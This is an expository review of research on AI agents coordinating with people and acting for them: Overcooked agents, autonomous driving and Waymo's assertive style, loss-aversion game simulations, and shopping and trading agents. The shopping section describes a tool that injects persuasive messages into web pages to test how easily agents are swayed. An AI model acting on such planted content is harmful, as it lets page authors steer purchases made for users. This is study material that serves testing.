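Most of the failures went away once the agents had practised in more situations. An agent might freeze because its partner has left a plate on an unusual counter, even if the two agree on how to divide the work. So Carroll's agent may have benefited from the human model partly because it saw a wider range of situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this explanation unlikely, but suggested testing it by training one agent on many kitchens.

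### Training with many partners in many kitchens

In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) trained an agent that practised only with itself, but in a constant supply of new, randomly generated kitchens. They tested it with 80 people in two kitchens it had never seen. It scored higher than an agent trained with a varied set of partners in a single kitchen, but lower than E3T, the leading single-kitchen method, which had practised in the test kitchens. However, people rated it higher than E3T, and it collided with them less often. Jha and colleagues suggest that an agent that adapts readily may score lower because it goes along with a person's poor strategy.

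Scores and ratings also diverge in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña et al., 2025) found that the team's final score only weakly predicted which agents 241 people preferred. The researchers left out agents that imitate people because the models weren't publicly available, so they couldn't test whether people like such partners more.

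Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, varied the partners as well as the kitchens. Training had two stages:

1. Several agents each learned by self-play across many kitchens. The researchers saved copies from early, middle and late in training, which gave them partners with different habits and levels of skill.
2. A new agent then learned to cooperate with all of these partners across many kitchens. It also learned to predict what the kitchen would look like one step later. To do this well, it had to anticipate its partner's next move.

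The training used no human games. The researchers then recruited 73 people, who each played one short game with each of six agents in one of two kitchens. The new agent had not trained in either kitchen, but it earned a significantly higher average score than the other five, four of which had trained in the test kitchens. People also rated it as more adaptable, less frustrating and less likely to get in their way.

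The agent seems to have learned to judge its partners' skill. Zhang and colleagues could estimate how skilled an artificial partner was from the agent's internal activity, and the estimates improved as the game went on. In games with people, the same method gave results that loosely matched how much experience the players said they had. The agent also used this information. In one situation, it was holding an onion near an available pot, while another pot needed only one more onion to start cooking. It tended to use the nearby pot and leave the other to its partner if the partner was skilled, but with a beginner it tended to fill the second pot itself so that at least one soup would get made.

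This is strong evidence that an agent can work well with people without imitating them in training. It is weaker evidence that human data would not help, because none of the other five agents had learned from human games either. An agent like Carroll's, trained across many kitchens with a good human model, might have done better. The evidence is also limited to short games in which all players had the same goal.

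Two smaller studies also found that adaptable agents work well with people. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), 40 people played Overcooked with agents that had practised with a range of deliberately imperfect partners. The best of these agents adjusted their conventions to different people. In *NestRL* (2026), 25 people rated an agent trained for mutual adaptation as more adaptive than PACE, one of the agents in Zhang's comparison.

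### Resembling people, knowing their conventions and adapting

"Human-like" can refer to several different abilities, which help by different amounts. Suppose an agent meets people in the corridors of a building where 90 percent of them keep right. An agent that resembles the average person also keeps right 90 percent of the time, so it passes people smoothly in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 percent of encounters. An agent that knows the convention always keeps right and succeeds 90 percent of the time. An agent that can see which way each person is heading, and moves in time, succeeds almost always.

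If the agents move to a building where 90 percent of people keep left, the agent that behaves like the people in its old building succeeds 18 percent of the time, and the agent that always keeps right succeeds 10 percent of the time. The agent that watches each person does as well as before. But watching takes time, and some games don't allow it. In Diplomacy, a player has to write the order to support an attack before seeing whether the ally is attacking.

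The evidence from these games is weakest for making agents resemble people. Carroll's imitation agent did worse than the agent that learned to respond to it, and Diplodocus plays less like a person than the players it simulates. Zhang's results support adapting, a form of prediction in which the agent learns about its partner during the game. This fits the view that agents should predict people without sharing their tendencies. Adapting also makes that view easier to put into practice, since the agent may not need a detailed human model beforehand.

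Knowledge of conventions can also come from a written agreement. Hanabi players see everyone's cards except their own and can give only a few hints, so many of them agree beforehand on what each hint will mean. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, had language models write programs to play the game. Some models received a written description of a set of conventions that human players use. The table shows average scores, out of 25, when the partner was either a bot trained on human games or a bot that follows the written conventions.

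| Agent | With bots trained on human games | With the bot that follows the conventions |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier self-play method designed to avoid arbitrary conventions | 19.7 | 5.2 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1, without the description | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1, with the description | 18.2 | 20.3 |
| Self-play with a penalty for departing from that program | 21.0 | 21.7 |

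With the description, the program scored almost as well with the convention-following bot as the bot did with a copy of itself (21.1). The last agent, which did even better, used a penalty similar to the one in piKL, but its anchor was a program based on written rules instead of an imitation of people. This supports the view that people and agents should agree on norms, because an agent can follow a convention it has read without first inferring anyone's preferences.

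The description helped only with a partner that followed the same conventions. Across the four models tested, it made no consistent difference to scores with the bots trained on human games. No people took part, and Chirra and colleagues warn against treating the results as evidence of safe or effective real-world coordination with people. The models had also learned from much human writing, so their programs may contain knowledge of human habits that didn't come from the description.

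### What the games leave out

None of these studies tests directly for a cognitive or emotional bias. Nobody reworded the rules to see whether players changed their strategy, or measured how much they disliked losses. Diplomacy players may hold grudges or defend a threatened centre too eagerly, and an agent that imitated their games would copy this, but the experiments don't separate such tendencies from conventions or lack of skill. In Overcooked, people are mostly slow or inexperienced.

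The difference matters because the penalty in piKL treats conventions and biases alike. Suppose a designer uses piKL for Ada's delegate and anchors it to her choices. She accepts the coin toss 5 percent of the time, and accepting is worth 5 more than refusing on average. The delegate accepts 8 percent of the time with λ = 10 and 89 percent of the time with λ = 1. A low λ can preserve a harmless convention, such as keeping right, because following it doesn't reduce the reward, but it removes Ada's caution because caution loses money on average. This is useful if her caution is a mistake, but if she prefers to avoid the risk, the designer has left part of what she wants out of the reward.

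The cup-stacking experiment by Kwon and colleagues comes closer to testing a bias, because most people chose a safe tower over one worth slightly more on average. Overcooked could include a similar choice between a reliable recipe worth 20 points and a risky one worth 21 on average. Researchers could then pair people with an agent that shares their caution, one that always cooks the risky recipe, and one that predicts their choice and helps them cook it. They would need to record how people felt about their partner as well as the score, since the cautious choice lowers the average score by design.

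## Evidence from road traffic

Drivers merge, brake and turn by guessing what the next car will do, and almost all learned to guess by driving among people. An autonomous car that drives differently from people can therefore cause a crash or a traffic jam even if it obeys every law. Copying people is risky too, because human drivers speed, roll through stop signs and look at their phones. A designer has to decide which human driving habits the car should copy.

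### Thirty minutes of human driving

Daphne Cornelisse and colleagues, in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, measured how much human driving an agent needs to learn from. They simulated nine-second traffic scenes with up to 32 cars, cyclists and pedestrians, and gave each a destination. An agent earned 1 for arriving and lost 1 for colliding or leaving the road. The reward didn't cover lanes, speed or giving way.

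Some agents learned from this reward alone, by self-play over 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving. Others had the same self-play training but were also penalized for departing from a network that imitated people, as Diplodocus was in Diplomacy. The researchers trained that network on between 10 minutes and 30 hours of human driving. They compared these agents with SMART, a leading imitation-based method, including a version trained on the full 52-day dataset.

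In the main test, an agent drove one car through 10,000 new scenes while everyone else followed the paths that real road users had taken. A collision counted as the agent's fault if its car was moving towards a vehicle in front.

| Training | Human driving used | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play, reward only | None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with penalty | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
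| Self-play with penalty | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with penalty | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Self-play with penalty | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| Imitation | 30 minutes | 12.5% | 17.9% | 16.8% |
| Imitation | 52 days | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% |

Training an agent with half an hour of human driving data cut its at-fault collisions by two-thirds. The agent also caused fewer than half as many of these collisions as one trained by the imitation method on 2,500 times as much data.

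Collisions were fewer and milder when the agent was trained with the penalty. The reward-only agent caused 213 collisions, and about 50 of them changed its speed by more than 15 miles per hour, the level above which the risk of serious injury rises substantially. An agent trained with the penalty caused 62 collisions, and only about one was that severe.

The reward-only agents crashed more, partly because they rushed. Training gave later rewards less weight, so an agent scored more by arriving sooner. The reward-only agents finished a scene in 3.8 seconds on average, often by swerving through narrow gaps, while agents trained with the penalty took 6.4 seconds. In the videos that Cornelisse and colleagues reviewed, the slower agents also kept more distance, cut in less and gave way at junctions.

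Some of the benefit may therefore come from driving more slowly, which a designer could encourage without human data. The earlier GIGAFLOW project produced natural-looking driving from self-play with a hand-written reward, but its designers had to tune nine terms. Cornelisse and colleagues didn't compare such a reward with theirs, so human data may not be necessary, though their experiment shows that using a little of it is an easy way to get compatible driving.

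### The costs of the human data, and traffic that can't react

With 30 minutes of human data, agents left the road in 1.4 percent of scenes, up from 0.6 percent without it. If no scene had both a collision and a departure from the road, the total failure rate was 3.4 percent with the data and 3.3 percent without it. On that assumption, agents with the data failed about as often, but had fewer collisions and left the road more. This change may still be worthwhile, because a car counted as off the road as soon as any part of it touched the edge. With three hours of data, the total fell to 2.8 percent.

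The agents may have learned this fault from the recordings. When the researchers replayed the human drivers' movements in the simulator, the car touched a road edge in 1.2 percent of scenes, partly because the simulator rounds each movement to the nearest one it allows.

Ten minutes of data reduced at-fault collisions but raised the total from 2.7 to 3.9 percent of scenes. Subtracting the at-fault collisions from the total shows that collisions that weren't the agent's fault rose from 0.6 to 2.5 percent. Recorded drivers can't react to the agent, so if it drives more slowly than the person it replaced, it may be hit from behind by a car that would have slowed down in real traffic.

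Replayed traffic can also make an agent look worse or better than it is. Real drivers might learn to work around a pushy car, as people worked around inflexible partners in Overcooked, or they might panic and swerve. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* that neither replayed paths nor simple rules capture how drivers respond to one another.

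Cornelisse and colleagues did test their agents against rule-based cars that keep a safe gap to the vehicle ahead, in the 200 scenes where the most paths crossed. There, 30 minutes of human data cut at-fault collisions from 4.9 to 2.6 percent against replayed traffic, but only from 3.8 to 2.8 percent against the rule-based cars. For agents that had practised on 10,000 maps instead of 50,000, the rate against rule-based cars rose slightly with the human data, from 3.2 to 3.5 percent. The lead over imitation also shrank to almost nothing in these scenes, because the imitation agent trained on 52 days of driving caused collisions in 2.7 percent of them against replayed traffic, compared with 2.6 percent for the agent that used 30 minutes of data.

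The case for learning human conventions is therefore strong in ordinary scenes with recorded traffic but weaker in crowded scenes or when other cars react, and no people drove in any of these tests.

### Waymo's more assertive cars

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. For years its cars yielded so readily that other drivers could count on them to wait. In 2025, riders and residents in San Francisco noticed that the cars had started to drive more like human drivers.

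Waymo confirmed the change. In *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), a Wall Street Journal report, Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management, said the company wanted its cars to be "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco, because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. He gave the example of a delivery truck blocking the lane on a road with a double yellow line. The law forbids crossing the line but also forbids obstructing traffic. A human driver would go round the truck, and Waymo's cars now do the same.

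According to SFist, David Margines, another product director, told the San Francisco Chronicle that an assertive driver is "more predictable" because it does what people expect other drivers to do. He also said the company's data showed that the more human-like behaviour was safer, though SFist had not seen the data.

There is another argument for assertiveness, which neither report includes. A car that always gives way is like a responder in the ultimatum game who accepts any offer. Once other drivers learn that it always yields, they go first every time, and the car can wait a long time at a busy junction.

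Assertive cars are more predictable to some people than to others. A driver stuck behind the delivery truck probably expects the car in front to go round it. But Marc Schreiber, a pedestrian whom Bindley interviewed, was startled when a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had walked past its bonnet. People in San Francisco had also had years to get used to cautious Waymos, so one that suddenly drove like a taxi driver may have surprised them more than a taxi would.

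Some passengers preferred the new style. Jennifer Jeffries, who had spent nearly 3,000 minutes in Waymos, used to avoid taking them downtown because they got stuck behind double-parked cars. Later she found them at least as agile as an Uber driver. But the change didn't eliminate excessive caution everywhere. In Axios' *What San Francisco readers really think about Waymo* (May 2026), one reader described cars that froze or overreacted to minor obstacles and held up traffic.

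### Which incidents belong to the change

Passing a stopped truck is the clearest case, because Ludwick himself said the cars now do it. The Chronicle also listed rolling starts at crosswalks, in which a car begins to move when a pedestrian has nearly finished crossing. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco who has been documenting the cars' behaviour, observed that they had become more anticipatory and assertive in general.

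Even at crosswalks, though, it is hard to tell what the new software changed. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) summarises a test by the Washington Post journalist Geoffrey Fowler, who recorded more than a dozen Waymos driving past as he tried to cross at a marked crosswalk. Fowler published his test before the reported change, so a similar complaint from late 2025 may describe an old fault.

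The best-known complaint is about a Waymo that made a U-turn in front of a sign forbidding it, one night in September 2025 in San Bruno, south of San Francisco. Two police officers saw the turn, pulled the car over and spoke to a Waymo operator, but California police could not yet ticket a car without a driver. Ludwick would not discuss particular incidents. The car might have made the turn because its policy was assertive or because it failed to detect the sign, and the public reports don't show which.

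The evidence for other incidents is weaker. A San Francisco resident told Bindley that a friend had seen a Waymo roll through a stop sign, but Waymo says it designs its cars to stop completely. In *Waymo Has Been Reprogramming Its Robotaxis to Drive More Aggressively*, Wilkins attributes a robotaxi's drive into a police standoff to the new driving style and mentions it alongside collisions with a dog and a cat, but he offers no evidence beyond the timing.

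Drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, but Waymos drove past such buses in Atlanta and Austin. Waymo recalled the software in December 2025. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration began to examine whether the recall had worked on 6 November 2026, in a query covering 2,895 vehicles. The agency said most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo had finished installing the corrected software. Waymo reported no collisions in its recall filing.

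St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, writes that schools in Austin reported 19 violations and schools in Atlanta reported six. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026.

A recall query opens an investigation and is not a finding of fault. Most of the incidents could have happened after the fix even if they had become rarer per mile, because that period lasted almost a year and Waymo's mileage was growing. But if the fix had fully worked, there would have been no incidents after it.

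Neither report links the school-bus incidents to the assertive style. Some happened in the same months as the change, but Waymo treated them as a software defect. The company's argument about predictability wouldn't justify them in any case, because people expect cars to stop for a school bus.

### What the crash figures compare

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. They had about 3 crashes with a serious injury or a death, 95 percent fewer than the 58 expected for human drivers over the same distance. Both comparisons include crashes regardless of who caused them.

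The comparison group is all human drivers of passenger vehicles on non-freeway roads in the same areas. Waymo weights their crash rates towards the neighbourhoods where its own cars drive most, and adjusts the human injury figures for the roughly one third of such crashes that people don't report. It can't adjust for the time of day. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts are also concerned that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped.

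The average human crash rate includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Waymo has compared its software with a model of a sober, attentive driver, but only in studies of how well each avoids collisions. It can't calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state. The figures therefore show that Waymos are safer than the drivers now on those streets, but not how much safer they would be than an attentive driver.

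The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) independently reached a similar result in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers removed duplicate reports and incidents too minor for a person to report to the police, which left 64 driverless Waymo crashes in about 50 million miles. Waymo's crash rate was 68 percent lower than human drivers', and 81 percent lower for crashes with injuries. The reduction was only 35 percent in San Francisco, and in Austin, where Waymo had driven little, the rate was 4 percent higher. IIHS also criticised the federal reporting system because it doesn't require companies to disclose their mileage. Waymo does so voluntarily, but other companies don't, so nobody can calculate those companies' crash rates.

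The IIHS study covers 2021 to 2024, before Waymo's cars began driving more assertively. Waymo's own total includes miles from before and after the change. In December 2025, Bindley reported a 91 percent reduction in serious crashes, when the company put its total at 100 million miles. Most of the miles in the newer figure came later, and the reduction has grown to 95 percent. This rough comparison makes it unlikely that assertive driving caused a large rise in serious crashes. It doesn't support Margines's claim that assertiveness made the cars safer, because Waymo also improved its software in other ways and drove a different mix of streets.

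The breakdown by crash type also bears on his argument. Waymos had 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers would have had, but only 48 percent fewer rear-end injury crashes. Rear-end crashes accounted for 88 of Waymo's roughly 182 injury crashes. If drivers misjudge when a Waymo will brake, the effect should appear in these crashes. But the published totals don't separate crashes in which a Waymo was hit from those in which it hit someone else, or compare the old driving style with the new one. Waymo could test the claim by publishing rear-end crash rates on the same streets before and after the update.

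### Conventions, errors and expected rule-breaking

Leaving a normal gap, driving at the pace of traffic and taking turns at a four-way stop are conventions. A car gains by following them because everyone else does. In simulations by Cornelisse and colleagues, agents learned these habits from 30 minutes of driving and their at-fault collisions became rarer and milder, which supports copying the conventions.

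Errors such as inattention are different, because other drivers gain nothing when an autonomous car copies them. The San Francisco Chronicle (2025) reports that Waymo's representatives often point out that its software is never drunk, distracted or bored, and that one said it avoids "emotional decisions". The crash figures are consistent with a benefit from avoiding these errors. In Waymo's data, for example, injury crashes involving a single vehicle were 97 percent less common than among human drivers. But the comparison can't separate the benefit of constant attention from that of better sensors or lower speeds.

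An agent can learn conventions from people without learning all their errors. In the study by Cornelisse and colleagues, a network that imitated 30 minutes of human driving reached its destination without crashing or leaving the road in 37 percent of tests against replayed traffic. A second agent, trained with a reward and a penalty for departing from that network's behavior, did so in 97 percent, because the reward outweighed the penalty where imitation led to a crash.

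Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) had already found this on a smaller scale in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*. When they replayed the human actions in their data, cars went off the road more than 12 percent of the time. Agents trained with a penalty for departing from those actions went off the road only 2 to 4 percent of the time in the scenes they were trained on. Most of the bad actions probably came from converting the recordings into steering commands, since real drivers don't leave the road that often.

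Neither experiment shows what would happen with data from careless drivers. The human data in the 2026 study came from experts driving Waymo's own vehicles. Cornelisse and colleagues left out the surrounding traffic, partly because they couldn't be sure how well those people drove. Their choice of whom to imitate therefore removed many human errors before training began. A car on the road still has to predict other drivers' errors and leave more room for a driver who may not have seen it.

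Training on a simple reward is much less reliable at removing illegal habits. The reward in these simulations punished collisions and leaving the road, but not an illegal U-turn or a rolling stop. If people in the data often made such moves without crashing, the agent would learn them too, because it is penalized for departing from human driving. Designers who want the car to obey traffic laws have to build those laws into the training separately.

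Some rule-breaking helps the people nearby, as when a car crosses a double yellow line to clear a blocked lane. In other cases one person gains time and another bears the risk. Suppose that full stops at quiet junctions lead to 2 minor rear-end crashes per million stops, because drivers behind expect the car to roll on. Rolling through reduces these to 1 but adds 0.2 collisions with pedestrians. If hitting a pedestrian does ten times as much harm as a minor rear-end crash, the total harm rises from 2 to 3. A company that counted only crashes would still call the change an improvement, because the number of crashes falls from 2 to 1.2.

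These numbers are invented. Waymo's real record with pedestrians is good, with 7 injury crashes compared with an expected 93 for human drivers, but it combines the cars' old driving style with the new one. So far, the public evidence that the cars are safer when they break rules as people do is the company's own account of data it hasn't released. Before a designer copies such a habit, it would be useful to compare its effects on each group of road users, including pedestrians who expect the car to wait.

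## What happens when people compete with AI agents or delegate to them

In a market or negotiation, someone who dreads losses might do badly against an agent without that bias. If Ada instead has an agent trade or bargain for her, the result depends partly on whether the agent shares her biases, has different ones or has none.

### Loss-averse players against reward maximisers

Waldner and colleagues simulated such contests in seven games, each with two players who choose between two actions. They compared three types of player:

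- The AI learner keeps a running estimate of what each action earns and usually picks the action with the higher estimate. It also tries random actions, less often as time goes on.
- The loss-averse learner estimates payoffs in a similar way, but tracks how often its opponent chooses each action and applies prospect theory when it picks. It represents a person who has to learn the game, or an agent acting for that person.
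- The informed player represents a person who knows every payoff. It assumes its opponent will make the best reply to whatever it does, picks the action that then earns it most, and never learns.

The reference point starts at zero and changes during the game. Under one rule, each new reference point is 95 percent of the old one plus 5 percent of the latest payoff. A player who earns 3 every round has a reference point of about 1.5 after 14 rounds and 2.8 after 50, when a payoff of 2 feels like a loss. A second rule applies the same method to the opponent's payoffs, and a third uses the payoff the player expects.

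Each run lasted 50,000 steps, and the main results come from the last 5,000. In the "one-off" version of each game, the players chose without memory of earlier rounds, while in the repeated version the learners could take the last two rounds into account.

### Results from the seven games

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player earns more by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both earn more if neither betrays than if both do. Almost every pair ended in mutual betrayal, so loss aversion made little difference.

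In Matching Pennies, each player shows one side of a coin. One player wins 1 if the sides match, and the other wins 1 if they don't. The safe policy is to show each side half the time. In the one-off version, the AI learner drifted from this policy when it faced the loss-averse learner, and the loss-averse learner earned more as a result. This happened under all three rules for the reference point.

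In the repeated version, some players showed one side nine times as often as the other, but earnings stayed nearly even. A player who shows heads 90 percent of the time still wins half the rounds against an opponent who splits evenly. Waldner and colleagues write in their summary of the game that neither type of learner had a clear advantage in rewards, which is hard to reconcile with their one-off result.

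The loss-averse learner did badly in Battle of the Sexes, a game in which two players want to attend an event together but prefer different ones. Each earns 3 at their own favourite, 2 at the other's favourite, and nothing if they go to different events. In the one-off game, the loss-averse learner mostly went to the AI learner's favourite. Under two of the reference rules, it still went alone to its own favourite about 10 percent of the time, which cut its average from 2 to about 1.8. Waldner and colleagues attribute this to diminishing sensitivity, since both options were worth so much more than the reference point that the learner gave little weight to the difference between them.

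In the one-off Stag Hunt, two hunters earn 3 each if both hunt the stag and 1 each if both hunt hares. If they choose differently, the one hunting a hare earns 2 and the other gets nothing. Pairs of AI learners settled on hares and so did worse than most other pairs, which caught the stag, including pairs of loss-averse learners under two of the three reference rules. Hunting the stag earns more on average whenever the partner is more than 50 percent likely to do the same, so two reward-maximising AI learners could have stayed with the stag if they had learned to expect it of each other.

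In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 1. If neither swerves, both lose 10. The paper's account of the one-off game is inconsistent. In the detailed results, the loss-averse learner beats the AI learner under two of the three reference rules, but according to the summary, the loss-averse learner struggled and never kept to its best action. The game is therefore weak evidence that either learner has the advantage.

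When two informed players met in Chicken, they crashed every time, and in Battle of the Sexes they always went to different events, because each assumed the other would give way. This looks like human stubbornness, but it isn't caused by loss aversion. An informed player compares outcomes it regards as certain, and a larger certain payoff always has a higher felt value, wherever the reference point is. An expected-utility player that followed the same procedure would therefore crash too.

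Economists devised the last two games to show how prospect theory can contradict standard predictions. In Crawford's Counterexample, all pairs settled on fixed actions instead of mixing them. Waldner and colleagues take this as confirmation, but standard theory also predicts fixed actions with the payoffs printed in their paper, because each player has one action that is better whatever the other does. In the one-off version of Ochs' game, prospect theory changed nearly half of the loss-averse learner's choices under two of the reference rules, but no pair settled exactly on the equilibrium theorists had predicted for such players.

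Waldner and colleagues conclude that changes in behaviour did not reliably affect the players' earnings, so neither type of player had a clear overall advantage. Both types are simple programs, and no people took part.

The AI learner also has no model of its opponent's biases and learns only which actions have brought rewards. The results therefore don't apply to a trader who knows that Ada would pay about 21 to get rid of a bet worth 5. Loss aversion may hurt people a lot when an opponent looks for it, even if it hurts them little otherwise.

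### Shopping agents

The loss-averse learner has a person's preferences because its designers built them in. A real delegate today would probably run on a language model, which has tendencies from its training.

Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, tested AI agents with ABxLab, a tool that alters web pages before an agent sees them. In each trial, the agent looked at two similar products in an online shop and put one in the cart. The researchers used 50 pairs of products and added one of ten messages to one product in the pair or to neither. One message called the product a best seller, and another said that the review site Wirecutter had made it a top pick. They ran more than 80,000 trials with 17 models, and 30 people made 1,500 choices between the same pairs.

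The table shows how much each feature changed the chance of choosing a product, in percentage points, for five of the models.

| | Higher rating | Lower price | Added message | Seen first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +46.7 | +32.5 | +37.2 | −9.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +48.8 | +33.8 | +31.2 | −2.0 |
| GPT-5 | +61.8 | +24.5 | +13.4 | +16.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +64.7 | +30.2 | +1.4 | +5.2 |
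| GPT-4.1 Nano | +2.9 | −0.9 | +0.5 | +88.8 |
| People | +5.0 | +9.4 | +9.9 | +4.0 |

Most models responded in the same direction as people but much more strongly. They behaved roughly as if they were using the take-the-best heuristic, comparing ratings first, and the size of a difference mattered less than whether there was one. When the researchers chose pairs with equal ratings, the effect of a lower price on Llama 4 Maverick rose from 30 to 93 points. When prices were equal too, the effect of the added message on GPT-5 rose from 13 to 53 points.

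Buying the cheaper or better-rated product was a sensible default, because the user had stated no preferences. GPT-4.1 Nano nearly always bought whichever product it was shown first, which is harder to defend.

In a further test with six models, Cherep and colleagues added a sentence about the user. When it said that the user didn't trust expert recommendations, those recommendations had almost no effect. But the effects of these sentences were nearly all-or-nothing. When the sentence said that the user was on a tight budget, price dominated the agent's choices and ratings counted for little. If Ada told her agent she was on a tight budget, it might buy a cheaper kettle even though she might want to pay a little extra for a much better one.

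These models are no longer the newest, but others have the same problem. *Nudging Decision Models* (2026) adapted a shopping experiment for three models of a new type, which pick from a list of options without generating text. Nudges influenced these models too, especially nudges that people respond to without much thought.

### Trading agents

In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) had 14 language models trade shares in simulated markets. Each trader started with 100 in cash and four shares, and trading lasted 20 rounds. Cash earned 5 percent per round. Each share paid 0.4 or 1.0 per round with equal probability, an average of 0.7. At the end, each share was redeemed for 14, so a share was always worth 0.7/0.05 = 14. Ouyang and Sui told the traders this value and instructed them to be rational and maximise profit.

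Human investors tend to sell shares that have risen since they bought them and keep shares that have fallen, which economists call the disposition effect. It is usually an error, because what someone paid for a share doesn't affect what it will earn. Ouyang and Sui found that language models were 4 to 5 percentage points more likely to be net sellers when the price was above the average they had paid, or 2 to 3 points after accounting for the models' own price forecasts.

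Some of that selling may have been sensible. The researchers treated the original four shares as if the trader had bought them at 14 each, so a trader who had bought no others counted as holding a gain whenever the price was above 14, which is also when the shares were overpriced.

The evidence that the models chased trends is stronger. After the price rose by 10 percent, they raised their forecasts for the next ten rounds by about 4 to 6 percentage points, although they had information showing that a share's value was constant. They also acted on their forecasts more consistently than human investors usually do, so a mistaken forecast was more likely to lead to a bad trade.

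The size of the bubbles depended heavily on the model. When all 20 traders ran on Llama 3.1 70B, the price was typically about 11 away from the true value of 14, compared with about 0.2 when they ran on the later Llama 3.3 70B. If Ada's trading agent switched from one version to the other, it could trade very differently even though her preferences hadn't changed.

Telling the traders to chase trends made bubbles larger, and telling them to focus on the true value made bubbles smaller.

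### Answers to standard questions about bias

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave language models 16 questions that psychologists have used to study people. One pair works like the disease problem. Both questions offer a choice between ending up with $1,500 for certain and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000, but the first describes the options as gains and the second as losses. Most people take the sure amount in the first and gamble in the second.

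Larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers to the six questions about preferences. Claude 3 Opus gave the typical human answer to four of them, compared with three for the smaller Claude 3 Haiku and one for the older Claude 2. On the ten questions about beliefs, such as judging probabilities, larger and newer models gave more rational answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro got all ten right, while its smaller version got five and its predecessor two. Telling a model to think like a rational investor reduced its biases only modestly.

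Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback makes models' preferences more human-like, but they didn't test this. The models they studied date from 2023 and 2024, so the pattern may not hold for current ones. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) notes that training data contain many reports of experiments involving people and money, so a model that answers a hypothetical question about money may only be reproducing the human attitudes described in them.

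Either way, the tendencies don't come from the user. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) found that most of the models it tested kept the same relative attitude to risk across very different tasks, and that this attitude differed between models. Ada might therefore get a cautious delegate from one company and a bold one from another, even if she told neither anything about herself.

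### Comparing an agent with its own user

Unlike these experiments, *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared an agent's choices with those of the person it was acting for. In the study, 267 people chose between two lotteries in each of 13 problems, then wrote instructions for an agent that would make similar choices for them. They later chose in 13 new problems. Claude Opus 4.5 chose for each person in the same new problems, using either their past choices or their instructions. Participants had reason to take care because one decision by them or by an agent could determine their bonus.

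| What the agent knew about the person | Choices that matched the person's own |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Written instructions | 71% |
| 13 past choices | 74% |

Seeing a person's past choices helped the agent match only about one more choice in every 13. Many choices were easy to predict without knowing the person because one lottery was clearly better. The agent that saw past choices matched people 99 percent of the time on the easiest problems, but only about 70 percent of the time on the others, where guessing would match 50 percent.

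Ellis and Huang also counted how often each person broke a rule of expected utility theory. Suppose someone prefers a sure prize to an 80 percent chance of a larger one. If both probabilities are divided by four, the choice is between a 25 percent chance of the smaller prize and a 20 percent chance of the larger one. Under the theory, the person should still choose the smaller prize, but many people switch to the larger one.

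Each person could show up to four reversals of this kind across the problems. The researchers estimated that an agent given written instructions matched 77 percent of the choices of people who showed no reversals, but only 61 percent for people who showed four. For an agent given past choices, the estimate fell less, from 78 to 68 percent.

People with many reversals may also be less consistent in general, and earlier experiments found that people often value the same gamble differently on different days. Ellis and Huang didn't ask people the same questions twice, so we don't know how close to 100 percent any agent could get. A standard expected-utility model fitted to each person's past choices did about as well as the language model, at 75 percent, and a prospect-theory model gave similar results.

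The researchers also gave an agent both the past choices and the instructions. When these pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67 percent of the time and GPT-5.4 followed them 49 percent of the time. Someone like Ada, who refuses good bets, might still write "take any bet that makes money on average". Whether her agent copied her caution or corrected it could depend partly on which model she used.

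Shopping experiments have found similar gaps between agents and their users. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025), agents that simulated particular customers usually matched those customers' decisions about whether to buy something but often picked a different product. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) cites a benchmark of 31,865 real shopping sessions, in which language models given only a prompt predicted users' next actions poorly.

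### Agents that bargain for their users

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 of the company's employees. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes, and the agents then traded without further human input. In the market whose deals were honored, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. One agent bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

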